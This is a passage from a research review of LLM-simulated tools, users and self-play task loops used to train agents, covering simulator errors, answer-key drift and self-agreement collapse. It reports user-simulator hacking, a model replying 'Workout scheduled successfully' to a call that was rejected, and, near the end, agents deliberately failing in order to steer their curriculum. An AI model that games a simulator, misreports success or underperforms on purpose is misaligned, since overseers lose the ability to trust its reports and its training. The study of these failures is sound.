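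Liu, Hui and colleagues scored the reply and the resulting state separately, and each had to match exactly. The table shows how often the state was right, from the worst to the best of seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Changes the call makes to stored data | Calls tested | Correct resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% |
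| 3 | 50 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

Over all 400 calls, the models got the state right 32.5% to 42.3% of the time. Turning on their reasoning modes changed the range only to 39.0–43.5%. Accuracy partly recovers in the last row because of repetitive changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, where a model has to find one pattern and copy it.

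Exact matching exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some calls write the current time or a newly generated identifier into the data, and no model could predict those values from the code. But such values appear in only 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Stronger models have appeared since the test and may score higher.

One call checks a one-time login code and should update five fields. Six of the seven models predicted its reply correctly, but none predicted the right state. Three of those six did not mark the login as verified, so the simulated service would report a successful check and still hold an unverified login. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the state errors on calls with three or more changes came with a fully correct reply. An agent in training would see no sign of the error until a later call depended on the missing change.

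Other errors made the simulated environment stricter. When a call submitted three valid wildlife sightings, four models rejected it for reasons that appear nowhere in the code. One said the sightings were duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart, and the other three rejected valid latitudes. In another case, a model refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although its prompt listed the task as in progress.

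The benchmark also contains a real case like the failed booking. When given a call that the program rejects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied "Workout scheduled successfully", even though it correctly predicted no change to the stored data. A judge that reads only the transcript would probably reward this call, while a checker that reads the data would not. Liu, Hui and colleagues do not count how many errors favour the agent, so their figures measure how unreliable these simulators are, but not how lenient.

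The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues reports much higher accuracy, about 99% per step, for language models in structured text games. Those models had trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs of the same games, whereas EnvSimBench uses general models and unfamiliar tools. Training helps less on EnvSimBench. A small model that Liu, Hui and colleagues trained for the purpose reached 45.3% overall, slightly better than any of the seven general models, but got only 2% of the five-change calls right. Even with 99% accuracy per step, a model has only about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake, if the mistakes are independent.

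### Users who are too easy to please

When a language model plays a person, developers have no program to compare it with. They usually take a model trained as a helpful assistant and prompt it to act as a user. Such a model tends to state its request completely and clearly, and to accept whatever the agent proposes.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Given only a general description of what the user wants, the model learns to write the user's next message or end the conversation. It starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to be an assistant. Starting from a finished assistant gave worse results. Better assistants also made worse simulated users, so using a more capable chatbot as the simulator may make the simulator more lenient.

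The researchers then had GPT-4o try to solve coding and maths problems in conversation with a simulated user. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% of the time when UserLM-8b did.

A lower score does not prove that the second user is more realistic, because a simulator that garbled the problem would also lower it. Other tests do provide evidence that UserLM-8b is realistic. Its opening messages are about as varied as real ones, with 94.55% unique words by the researchers' measure, compared with 94.01% for people and 74.42% for GPT-4o. Two more tests measure excessive agreement directly. In one, the assistant claims not to know the answer to a quiz question and asks the user for it. In the other, the assistant suggests doing something different from what the user requested. UserLM-8b kept to its role and its original request better than the prompted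 assistants did.

#### Training against a predictable customer

Naous and colleagues tested a finished assistant, which could not adapt to either user. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent as it trained against a simulated user for hundreds of steps. The agent serves customers by reading and changing a real database, and its reward depends on how close the database comes to a target state. Only the customer is simulated, by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2.

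They trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice, once with the simulated customer's temperature set to 0.1, which made its replies highly predictable, and once with it set to 1.0. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with two different models as the customer.

The agent with the predictable customer earned higher training rewards and reached them sooner. When DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the customer in the test, this agent's scores stayed high throughout. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its scores rose and then fell. On the retail tasks, they peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 had lower training rewards, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first agent.

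Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking, and suggest that the first agent had learned phrases that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The reward came from the database, so a customer's false thanks could not have earned the agent anything. Any benefit had to come from what the customer revealed or from how predictably it replied. The published curves do not distinguish these two sources, and an agent that had simply grown used to one customer's manner of speaking would produce the same pattern. The test shows that the skill failed to transfer to another simulator, GPT-4.1. That it would also fail with people is only an inference.

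The finding also bears on LOGIGEN's main result. The agent solved 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks after training, up from 40.7% before. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and the test. Training used the safer temperature of 1.0, but a test with a customer played by a different model would be more convincing.

#### Calibrating the simulated user

Adding randomness to a simulated user makes it less predictable but no less agreeable. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, trained the simulator before using it to train an agent. They found that a simulated user that is only prompted often accepts wrong work or gives away the correct solution, which is in its prompt.

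In the experiments, an agent works with a user to edit a document or solve a maths problem. The reward compares the agent's final text or answer with the correct one. The document score, BLEU, measures how much wording two texts share. Each figure is an average of three runs, reported with the spread between them.

| How the agent trained | Document score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 |
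| On recorded conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 |
| With a prompted user | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 |
| With a calibrated user | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 |

In document editing, practice with the prompted user left the agent worse than no practice at all, probably because the user leaked answers. If the user keeps supplying pieces of the target text, the agent can earn a high reward by copying them, and learns little about how to manage when a stricter user withholds them. In maths, practice with the prompted user did no such damage, and the calibrated user's lead of 2.2 points is smaller than the spread between runs, so a lenient user does not seem to harm every kind of training.

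Wang, Yuan and colleagues also bound how far a simulated user can mislead. Let δᵢ be the difference between the simulated and real users' probabilities for the next reply at turn i, summed over all replies. Let H be the number of turns, counted from zero, and R the largest reward for a single turn. A policy's return with the simulated user then differs from its return with real users by at most

R × [Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ_(H−1)].

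Early differences count most because they affect every later turn. If every δᵢ is 0.02, meaning that the simulator puts 1% of its probability on the wrong replies, the bound is 1.1R over 10 turns, out of a possible 10R. Over 40 turns it is 16.4R out of 40R. In the experiments, the only reward comes at the end, so the worst case grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of turns.

The simulator was calibrated on conversations in which a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. This brought the small model's behaviour closer to the large one's, but whether it also came closer to people's is untested. Naous and colleagues used real conversations but did not train an agent against their simulator, so the obvious next experiment is to train an agent against a simulator calibrated on real conversations.

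### When the simulated office taught more than the real one

A result from Simia-RL counts against all this. Li, Inan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter agent on office tasks that use one application, such as a calendar or a spreadsheet. They trained one version in the benchmark's own software and another in o4-mini's imitation of it. They then tested both on harder tasks and scored the results with the benchmark itself.

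| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Practice in the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulator's better error messages. When the agent tries to schedule an event at a bad time, the real software returns a short, fixed failure message. The simulator returns an explanation of the conflict, such as an overlap with a lunch break, and the agent picks another time and succeeds.

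The lead is small. The percentages in the paper fit test sets of 51 and 55 tasks. If those were the sizes, the agent trained in the simulator solved two more tasks in one set and about three more in the other. Still, the simulator was at least as good as the real software for training, and because the benchmark did the final scoring, false successes reported by the simulator cannot account for the result. If the simulator was lenient, the agent still learned enough correct behaviour from it to compensate.

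A clear error message is a kind of help, like the hints in SEAL. The most direct test of this explanation would be to add the same messages to the real software without changing its rules. If the gain reappears, the messages caused it; otherwise, the simulator's rules or its judge must have made the difference.

Researchers could also replay the agent's recorded actions in both environments and count how often each accepts an action that the other refuses. They could check the lunch break the same way. If it is in the calendar, the agent learned from the message to look for conflicts, but if o4-mini made it up, the agent learned to respect a rule that doesn't exist. Third, they could compare o4-mini's verdicts with the benchmark's during training. A constant rate of disagreement would suggest noise, while a growing share of false successes would suggest that the policy was learning to produce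 them.

The gains were smaller in customer service. On two parts of τ²-Bench, reinforcement learning with a simulated environment raised one agent's average score from 49.3% to 51.0% and another's from 40.1% to 42.8%.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports larger gains for DreamGym, a system whose simulator reasons step by step about the result of each action. The simulator also draws on a store of past interactions, which initially contains real recordings. On WebArena, a benchmark of working websites, DreamGym beat every method it was compared with by more than 30%. In settings where ordinary reinforcement learning is possible but expensive, it matched GRPO and another standard method, PPO, with an agent trained only on synthetic interactions.

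DreamGym also forms a feedback loop with the agent, unlike the simulated users and tools above, which stay fixed while the agent learns. During training, it adds new interactions to its store and writes new tasks to challenge the current policy. The real recordings should help keep its predictions accurate. But if the new interactions include simulated ones, DreamGym could base later predictions on a false confirmation. Text world models that retrain on the results of real actions have some protection against this.

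### Environments written as code

The alternative is to use the language model only to write the environment as a program, which then responds to the agent. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 environments this way, with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks in areas such as shopping, travel and finance. For each environment, a language model writes a list of things users might want to do, then a database to support them, sample records to fill it, and the code for the tools. Writing 100 environments costs about $57.

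When an agent buys a ticket in such an environment, the program adds a row to the database, and the row is still there twenty calls later. Storing the state in a database prevents most silent changes to it, along with replies that the data doesn't support. Tool calls are also faster because they no longer need a language model to answer them. Agents trained only in these environments performed well on three benchmarks that the environments were not designed to resemble.

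A program can still be lenient if its author left out a rule. Wang, Xu and colleagues run each piece of generated code and return any error message to the language model for correction, up to five times. This catches code that crashes, but it misses a ticketing tool that never checks for a manager's approval, which runs without an error and issues the $1,400 ticket every time. To save money, the developers also accept errors in up to 10% of the output at each stage.

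LOGIGEN addresses missing rules by putting the rules in the database. A language model writes a company's policy, then turns it into triggers, which are small programs that the database runs whenever something tries to change a record. One example is a corporate travel service that requires approval above $1,000. If the agent tries to issue a ticket without the required approval, the trigger cancels the change and returns an error that identifies the broken rule, and the agent loses some reward. No tool can bypass a trigger, so the rule still applies even if a tool's own code omits the check. A second language model compares the triggers with the written policy, but if a rule were missing from the policy, the triggers would not enforce it and the comparison would not reveal the gap.

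Checks written in code can also misjudge success. LOGIGEN requires the final database to match a target exactly, apart from details such as timestamps. This prevents lenient judgments, but if a customer would have been happy with either of two flights, the agent fails for choosing the one not in the target.

Wang, Xu and colleagues consider such checks too brittle. They point out that the developers of WebArena, τ²-Bench and SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, all had to correct tasks with grading errors. In their own system, code compares the database before and after the attempt, and a language model makes the final decision from that comparison and the transcript. The model can then excuse an agent when a tool times out. It can also be too lenient again, though it would have to disregard the database to reward a booking that was not recorded there.

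A language model simulator may enforce the approval rule on one attempt and not on the next, so a policy that skips approval is rewarded only some of the time. If the rule is missing from a simulator written in code, skipping approval is rewarded on every attempt. This makes the shortcut easier for a policy to learn, but it also makes the bug easier for a developer to reproduce and fix.

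## Task writers and solvers that drift away from correct answers together

When people write the tasks for an agent, they usually supply the correct answers too. In many recent systems, one language model writes tasks, another solves them, and training updates both. The answers then have to come from a program, a document, a judge or the models themselves. If they come from the models, the two models can agree more and more while their answers become less accurate.

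The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes two influential loops that start without human-written tasks. Absolute Zero checks answers by running code, while R-Zero checks them against the solver's most common answer. Often a single model both writes and solves the tasks, using different prompts.

### Aiming for a success rate of one half

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train two seven-billion-parameter language models together. They call the first a simulator, but it writes whole tasks and does not respond to the agent's individual actions, so it is an environment generator. Each task comes with instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a way to grade the result. The second model is the agent, which attempts a batch of n tasks. If it succeeds on k of them, its observed success rate is p = k/n, and the generator's reward is

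exp(−β(p − 0.5)²).

The reward is 1 when the agent's success rate p is one half. It decreases as p moves away from one half in either direction, and does so faster when β is larger. The reasoning is the same as for learnability, p(1 − p).

The agent learns through GRPO. The generator learns by imitating its own tasks, with more weight on those from batches that earned a higher reward. A difficulty filter excludes batches with a success rate below 0.4 or above 0.6 from the generator's update. A penalty discourages the generator from moving away from its initial version, and a cap limits the size of each update.

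The filter probably does most of the selecting. At β = 10, for example, the batches that pass it have rewards between 0.90 and 1, so the best batch gets only about 10% more weight than the worst.

The agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 13.8% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60%. Its scores on five outside benchmarks also rose.

| Benchmark | Original model | After GenEnv |
|---|---|---|
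| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 14.2 | 54.5 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| API-Bank (tool use) | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Bamboogle (multi-step questions) | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| Average | 33.0 | 53.6 |

Much of this gain could come from reinforcement learning of any kind, since the original model had none on these tasks. A better comparison is with a generator that also wrote new tasks every epoch but was never trained. The trained generator led to a validation score 12.3% higher. Its tasks also led to slightly better results than 3.3 times as much data that a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote in advance (0.458 against 0.438).

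### What a coin flip earns

Suppose the grading is broken, and a coin flip decides whether each attempt passes. The expected success rate is then one half, and the number of passes varies from batch to batch just as it would for soundly graded tasks that the agent solves half the time. No reward that depends only on p can distinguish the two cases, whatever the value of β.

In batches of ten, the coin-flip tasks pass GenEnv's filter 66% of the time, compared with 34% for soundly graded tasks that the agent solves 70% of the time. The difference grows with training, because the agent's success rate on the sound tasks moves further from one half as it learns them, while its success rate on the coin-flip tasks stays at one half. A generator rewarded for regret would get no reward for the coin-flip tasks, since no policy can do better on them than the agent already does.

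Wrong answer keys can have the same effect as coin flips, because an agent that solves every task in a batch still scores 50% if half the stored answers are wrong. An agent could also keep its score at 50% by failing on purpose. GenEnv checks that the agent's attempts are well formed and that the grading program runs, but neither check would reveal a wrong stored answer. The benchmark gains show that enough of the tasks were sound to be useful, but not how many.

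In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), Dineen and colleagues measured this problem in a loop based on R-Zero. One model writes maths problems with answers, and gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's ten attempts agree on the most common answer. The solver then gets a reward for matching the writer's stated answer. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini solve the problems independently. With eight-billion-parameter models, the share of stated answers it judged correct fell from 81.4% in the first round to 45.5% in the second and 38.0% in the fifth.

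The difficulty filter did not remove the errors. Of the 510 problems that passed it in the last round, 465 were well posed, but only 163 had a correct stated answer. One problem asked how many seeds Sophie has left if she starts with 126 and plants 34 on Saturday and 58 on Sunday. The writer's answer was 92. All ten attempts gave the correct answer, 34, and the loop marked them wrong.

The solver did not get worse overall, perhaps because a wrong answer key has no effect on GRPO training when none of the solver's attempts match it. A wrong key does harm when some of the attempts give the same wrong answer. Over five rounds, the eight-billion-parameter solver's average benchmark score rose only from 38.9% to 39.4%, though a smaller solver's rose from 30.1% to 38.3%.

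### Seven combinations of rewards and gates

Developers can protect loops like these by basing rewards on true answers or by using a data gate, a filter that controls which generated tasks may enter training. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two protections separately. In its main experiment, one four-billion-parameter model both wrote short Python programs with inputs and predicted what each program would print.

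The gate runs every program twice and admits it only if both runs finish and print the same output. With the gate off, any response the system can parse enters training.

One version of the solver's reward gives 1 for matching the program's actual output. The other ignores the actual output and rewards each of 16 attempts according to how many of them gave the same answer. The task writer always gets a higher reward when the solver fails more often, but the system can judge failure against either the actual output or the output the writer claimed.

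The researchers repeated the experiment on a twin task that uses a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. The untrained model's accuracy was about 0.14 on coding and 0.53 on the twin task.

| Gate | Writer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Coding | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Actual output | Actual output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
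| On | Actual output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Actual output | Actual output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Actual output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Actual output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On coding, whether a run learned depended on the gate. All three gated runs learned, including one in which neither reward used the actual output. The four ungated runs all ended below 1%, even though both rewards used the actual output in one of them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* summarizes the study as showing that collapse is the default when either the gate or the grounding of the reward fails. The two gated runs with agreement rewards contradict the claim about grounding, since both learned.

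#### How agreement replaces correctness

Suppose 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other 6 give the right one. Under the agreement reward, each wrong attempt earns 10/16 and each right attempt earns 6/16. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of about +0.77 and −1.29, so training makes the wrong answer more common. Once all 16 attempts agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not push the policy back towards the right answer. This state is the self-agreement attractor, which training moves towards and then stays in.

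Pu and colleagues tracked this drift by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. In both ungated runs with agreement rewards, the difference approached 1 within about 200 steps, meaning that the solver's attempts agreed almost completely and were almost all wrong. With the gate on, the difference stayed near zero.

The same mechanism can reinforce correct answers when the most common answer is right, which probably explains why the gated runs succeeded. A model that is right only 14% of the time can still give the right answer more often than any other if its mistakes are scattered. If three of 16 attempts give the correct answer, each of them earns 3/16, while a mistake that occurs only once earns 1/16.

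One way to resist the attractor is to reward rare answers. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a fixed bonus for rare answers prevents collapse if it is added before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, but not if added afterwards. This is probably because the division magnifies small differences in agreement but not a bonus added later.

The ungated runs that rewarded the actual output failed differently, with the writer producing programs whose output changed from run to run, for example because Python had shuffled the order of a set. No prediction is reliably right for such a program, so the writer was rewarded when the solver failed, much as minimax training rewards a generator for an impossible maze. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but only partly explains why its accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%.

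#### A truthful writer and a faster collapse

Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the writer's reward used the actual output. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that such a writer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, and that the solver reaches a false consensus fastest on these.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with another they give, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs. The finding also rests on a difference in speed between two coding runs that both ended near zero. On the twin task, the run with the truthful writer ended higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. A grounded writer clearly did not prevent collapse, but it is uncertain why it would speed collapse up.

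#### Where the gate is not needed

Results on the twin task limit the main conclusion. Solvers rewarded for agreement also got worse on this task without a gate, so that failure is not specific to Python. But solvers rewarded for the actual output stayed close to their starting accuracy of 0.53, at 0.50 and 0.58. The interpreter cannot produce an ambiguous result, so it already serves the gate's most important function.

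These solvers kept their ability but did not clearly improve. With 150 test questions per run, chance can easily move a score by four points, so neither result is distinguishable from the baseline. Even the gated runs improved by only seven to ten points. The case for a gate is therefore strongest in environments that can produce tasks with no definite answer, such as ordinary Python.

#### Letting a few bad tasks through

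Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that admitted a fixed share of the programs that failed its check. Neither the writer's reward nor the solver's used the actual output.

Training signals changed before held-out accuracy did. At 5% leakage, the difference between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out tasks of the same kind only fell from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% leakage but dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

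The collapse took longer to show in an average over several kinds of test. At 40% leakage, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although the solver had almost entirely lost the skill it was training on. The average fell below its starting value only at 70% leakage.

In another run, the gate was strict for the first 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy kept pace with the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. The run that leaked 5% from the beginning lost much less accuracy. Either late leakage is more harmful or results vary considerably between runs, so the exact thresholds are less certain than the order in which the signals changed.

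The strict gate gave the best results, but late in training fewer than 1% of the writer's proposals entered the pool, and learning stopped once the solver had exhausted the stored tasks. Leakage did not help, and the researchers recommend adding tasks from outside instead.

### What running the code cannot correct

A program can run without errors and still not do what its specification says. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a model to read "at most n" as "fewer than n". The model then wrote short specifications and code to implement them, and tried to predict the results from the specifications alone. The stored answers came from running its code.

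In the first round of one run, all 431 tasks that the researchers could check contained the misreading. A gate like Pu and colleagues' would admit programs with this error, since they run reliably and always print the same result. After three rounds, the model gave the right answer in at most 3% of its attempts at test questions. When a copy without the misreading wrote the code for the answer key instead, the figure was between 23% and 58% in four runs. This is close to a best case, because the researchers knew the copy did not share the error.

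Running the code did correct mistaken beliefs about Python itself. For example, the original model often expected Python to round 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds it to 54. Two such beliefs had appeared in 61% and 41% of attempts, and their rates fell to between 4% and 19%.

Even a correct answer key may not affect the solver's training, because the loop trains only on tasks that the solver gets right between one and seven times out of eight. If the solver gives the right answer 1% of the time, only about 8% of tasks produce any correct answers, and the filter discards the rest as too hard. The researchers had also taught the model to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, an error it made in nearly every attempt. With the independent key, that error barely changed in one six-round run but declined in another.

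Corrections sometimes overshot. After learning that "at most" includes the limit, the model increasingly also counted the next value above the limit when the limit itself was missing from the list. For the list 2, 5, 8, this gives three values that are "at most 6" instead of two. The model's count was too high in 18% to 38% of attempts at such questions. Only 4 of the writer's 10,924 tasks covered this case, so the solver had almost no chance to learn from the training data that it shouldn't count the higher value.

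### Other ways to keep the answers honest

#### Making the writer's reward depend on validity

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, give the task writer nothing for an invalid task. If v is the solver's success rate, a valid task earns

1 − 2|v − ½|,

and an invalid one earns zero, with a further penalty if the system cannot parse it. The writer also works from a changing library of "skills", which are packages of rules, examples and checking programs for particular kinds of task.

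For tool calls, a task written with a skill has to follow the required format and pass the skill's own checks. The solver's ten attempts must also have a single most common answer that matches the writer's. This second rule would have rejected the problem about Sophie's seeds. It would also reject a hard problem that most attempts get wrong, and accept any problem that the writer and solver misunderstand in the same way.

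*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses a similar reward but does not rely on a vote. Its tasks are optimization problems, and a conventional program that solves such problems determines whether each one is valid.

Skill Self-Play raised the average tool-use score of a four-billion-parameter model from 60.2 to 66.7, compared with 64.1 for ordinary self-play, which doesn't use skills. On another model, it raised the score from 20.7 to 63.6, while ordinary self-play achieved almost nothing because the model initially had trouble following the required format and could not write valid tasks. Since ordinary self-play also filtered its tasks, the comparison is mainly evidence that the skills help. It does not show what would happen if the task writer's reward stopped depending on validity.

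#### Taking answers from documents

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the same model acts as both task writer and solver. As the writer, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. As the solver, it sees only the question, so it lacks information that the writer had.

SPICE raised one four-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 35.8% to 44.9%, and three other models gained between 5.7 and 11.9 points. It also did better than Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which writes questions without documents.

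Like GenEnv's, the writer's reward peaks at a 50% success rate, so it has the same weakness. A question counts as valid if it has the right format, whether or not the writer understood the passage. Documents make correct answers easier to produce, but the writer can still copy the wrong number or ask an ambiguous question and earn the full reward.

#### Training the judge too

Many tasks, such as writing a story or giving advice, have no single correct answer. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to such tasks with a judge that learns alongside the task writer and the solver. To keep the judge from reinforcing its own opinions, *J-Zero* trains it on pairs of answers ranked by how each was produced. In some pairs, the solver's answer ranks above the task writer's answer to the same task, and in others, an answer assembled from smaller subtasks ranks above the solver's direct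 answer.

They tested these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. The first kind of pair was right 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. The second kind was right only 21.1% of the time in the first round and stayed below 50% for three rounds, so training on these pairs initially taught the judge to prefer the worse answer. Later, these pairs were right 70% to 80% of the time.

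Despite this, J-Zero improved for all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two. With four-billion-parameter models, J-Zero's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, the scores reached 52.7 and 16.4, so training the judge accounts for less than half of each gain. The judge began as a model already trained to rate answers, which gave the loop an outside standard from the start. Language models grade the open-ended benchmarks, so part of that gain may reflect a style that such graders score highly.

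#### Rewarding tasks that teach something useful

A solver can learn very different things from two tasks that both have correct answers and the same success rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reward based on the direction in which a task would move the solver's parameters. A program calculates how the parameters should change to make a verified solution to the task more likely, then does the same for a set of reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

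In a coding loop guided by 32 maths problems, this reward led to an average coding score of 58.4%, against 56.9% for a reward based on difficulty. The maths scores were 50.4% and 47.7%, but they varied by up to about three points between training runs, so the maths lead is less certain. Python checked the answers in both cases, so the experiment tests whether the tasks were useful rather than whether they were correct.

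A second experiment used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The task writer could see the theorem whose proof served as the reference, and it learned to copy that theorem under new names. By iteration 75, near-copies made up 96% of the eligible proposals. Every copy was a valid task with a checkable proof, so a correctness check would have accepted them all.

Copying stayed below 0.5% when the reward was multiplied by a measure of how much the proposal differed from the original. The loop then solved as many theorems in 93 iterations as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. After 150 iterations the totals were nearly equal, at 2,031 theorems with the modified reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. Each method was run only once.

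### When the tasks become too similar

Dineen and colleagues, who tracked wrong answers in R-Zero, mainly studied loss of variety. They found that the writer settled on a small set of question types between the first and second rounds. The wording of its questions stayed about as varied, so common measures of repeated text did not reveal the change. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the larger writer's problems were within the intended range of difficulty.

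Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a different random 15% or 25% of the writer's words and word fragments in each batch, so the writer cannot keep using the same phrases. A small set is never blocked, which keeps the question format intact.

With the larger models, forbidding 25% raised the solver's average score from 39.4% to 43.8%. With the smaller ones, forbidding 15% raised the score from 38.3% to 39.3%, but forbidding 25% lowered it to 36.5%. The smaller writer may not have had enough other ways to express a problem.

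Dropout increased variety but reduced accuracy. In the larger writer's last round, 32.4% of its stated answers were correct with dropout and 38.0% without it. But more of its problems fell within the intended difficulty range with dropout, so it still produced 325 usable problems with correct answers, compared with 163 without dropout.

To test whether dropout improved the problems themselves, the researchers trained new solvers on only the problems whose answers another model had confirmed. The solver trained on problems written with dropout scored 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on ordinary R-Zero problems. The other model confirmed the answers to between a fifth and a third of the problems in each set, so a developer who combined dropout with this check would have to discard most of the writer's problems.

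## Whether an agent can steer the updates to its environment

When a solver's results decide which tasks come next, the solver has some control over its own future training. It could, for example, fail on purpose so that its tasks stay easy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that training can produce broadly similar behaviour in small artificial environments, mainly when an extra layer of selection compares several agents. Nobody appears to have shown such behaviour in a loop that trains language-model agents, or to have observed an agent planning to change its environment's updates.

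### Influence, learned steering and deliberate steering

Every agent in a co-adapting environment affects the updates. Usually this is mere influence, where the agent's behaviour changes the next environment but that change is not the reason for the behaviour. In learned steering, training reinforces the behaviour because the changed environment brings more reward later. The agent doesn't have to represent this process. In deliberate steering, the agent has a model of its own training, predicts how its behaviour will change the environment, and chooses the behaviour to bring about that change.

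All three can look the same to an observer. A researcher can distinguish steering from mere influence by updating the environment from a different agent's results and training again. The behaviour should then fade if training had reinforced it through the updates, but remain if it had some other cause. Showing that the steering is deliberate takes further evidence, such as written reasoning about the updates, or behaviour that changes as soon as the agent reads about a different update rule.

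The walking robot is a borderline case. Its world model wrongly predicts that short strides are dangerous, so the robot takes long ones and never collects the data that would correct the error. But it avoids short strides only because of that prediction, and it would avoid them just as much if the developers froze the model. The robot therefore influences the model's updates without steering them, and the uncorrected error lowers its reward. Steering would require an error that inflates the robot's reward, and a policy that exploits the error in the model but avoids it in the target environment, where a failed attempt would expose it.

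When a solver fails and then gets easier tasks, the curriculum is usually working as intended. The solver is steering only if it could have succeeded and training reinforced its failures because easier tasks followed. Scores can't distinguish genuine failures from deliberate ones because both count as zero, so a rule like GenEnv's, which targets a success rate of one half, responds to both in the same way.

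The hardest case to classify is a single model that both writes and solves tasks. In the ungated loop of Pu and colleagues, training rewarded the model for writing programs whose output it could not predict as a solver. The model changed its own environment, and training reinforced the change. This is better described as a task generator doing well on a flawed objective than as steering by the solver, because the reward went to the written tasks and the change made rewards for solving them scarcer. The solver would be steering if its attempts earned credit for their effect on what the writer learns. Developers could create that incentive by accident if they added the two rewards together and credited the sum to both kinds of output, because a failed solution would then earn credit for raising the writer's reward.

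### An argument in four premises

The case for expecting learned steering rests on four premises:

1. The updates to the environment depend on something the agent controls.
2. Some possible updates would raise the agent's later reward.
3. Training credits the agent's earlier behaviour with that later reward.
4. The agent can find the behaviour.

The first premise holds in any co-adapting environment, but an agent may control very little. In SEAL, for example, it could at most change which hints appear.

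The second premise may not hold, because easier tasks bring more reward but not always more reinforcement. Under GRPO, if an easier environment raises the rewards of all eight attempts at a task by the same amount, the advantages stay the same. The higher average then has no effect on the policy unless something compares rewards across environments, such as a developer choosing between saved versions of the agent.

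The third premise faces the most serious objection, that ordinary updates credit only the current episode. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is whatever unit developers choose to call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the period whose consequences affect the updates, and training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after it. The two often coincide, but a developer has to check the training process to know whether they do.

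Carlsmith describes an agent that once a day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day is an intuitive episode. Agents trained with simple policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, learn to take the point. But Carlsmith is unsure why this should always happen. An agent that starts the day with a gift of 10 points does much better than expected, which might reinforce the policy of giving that produced the gift.

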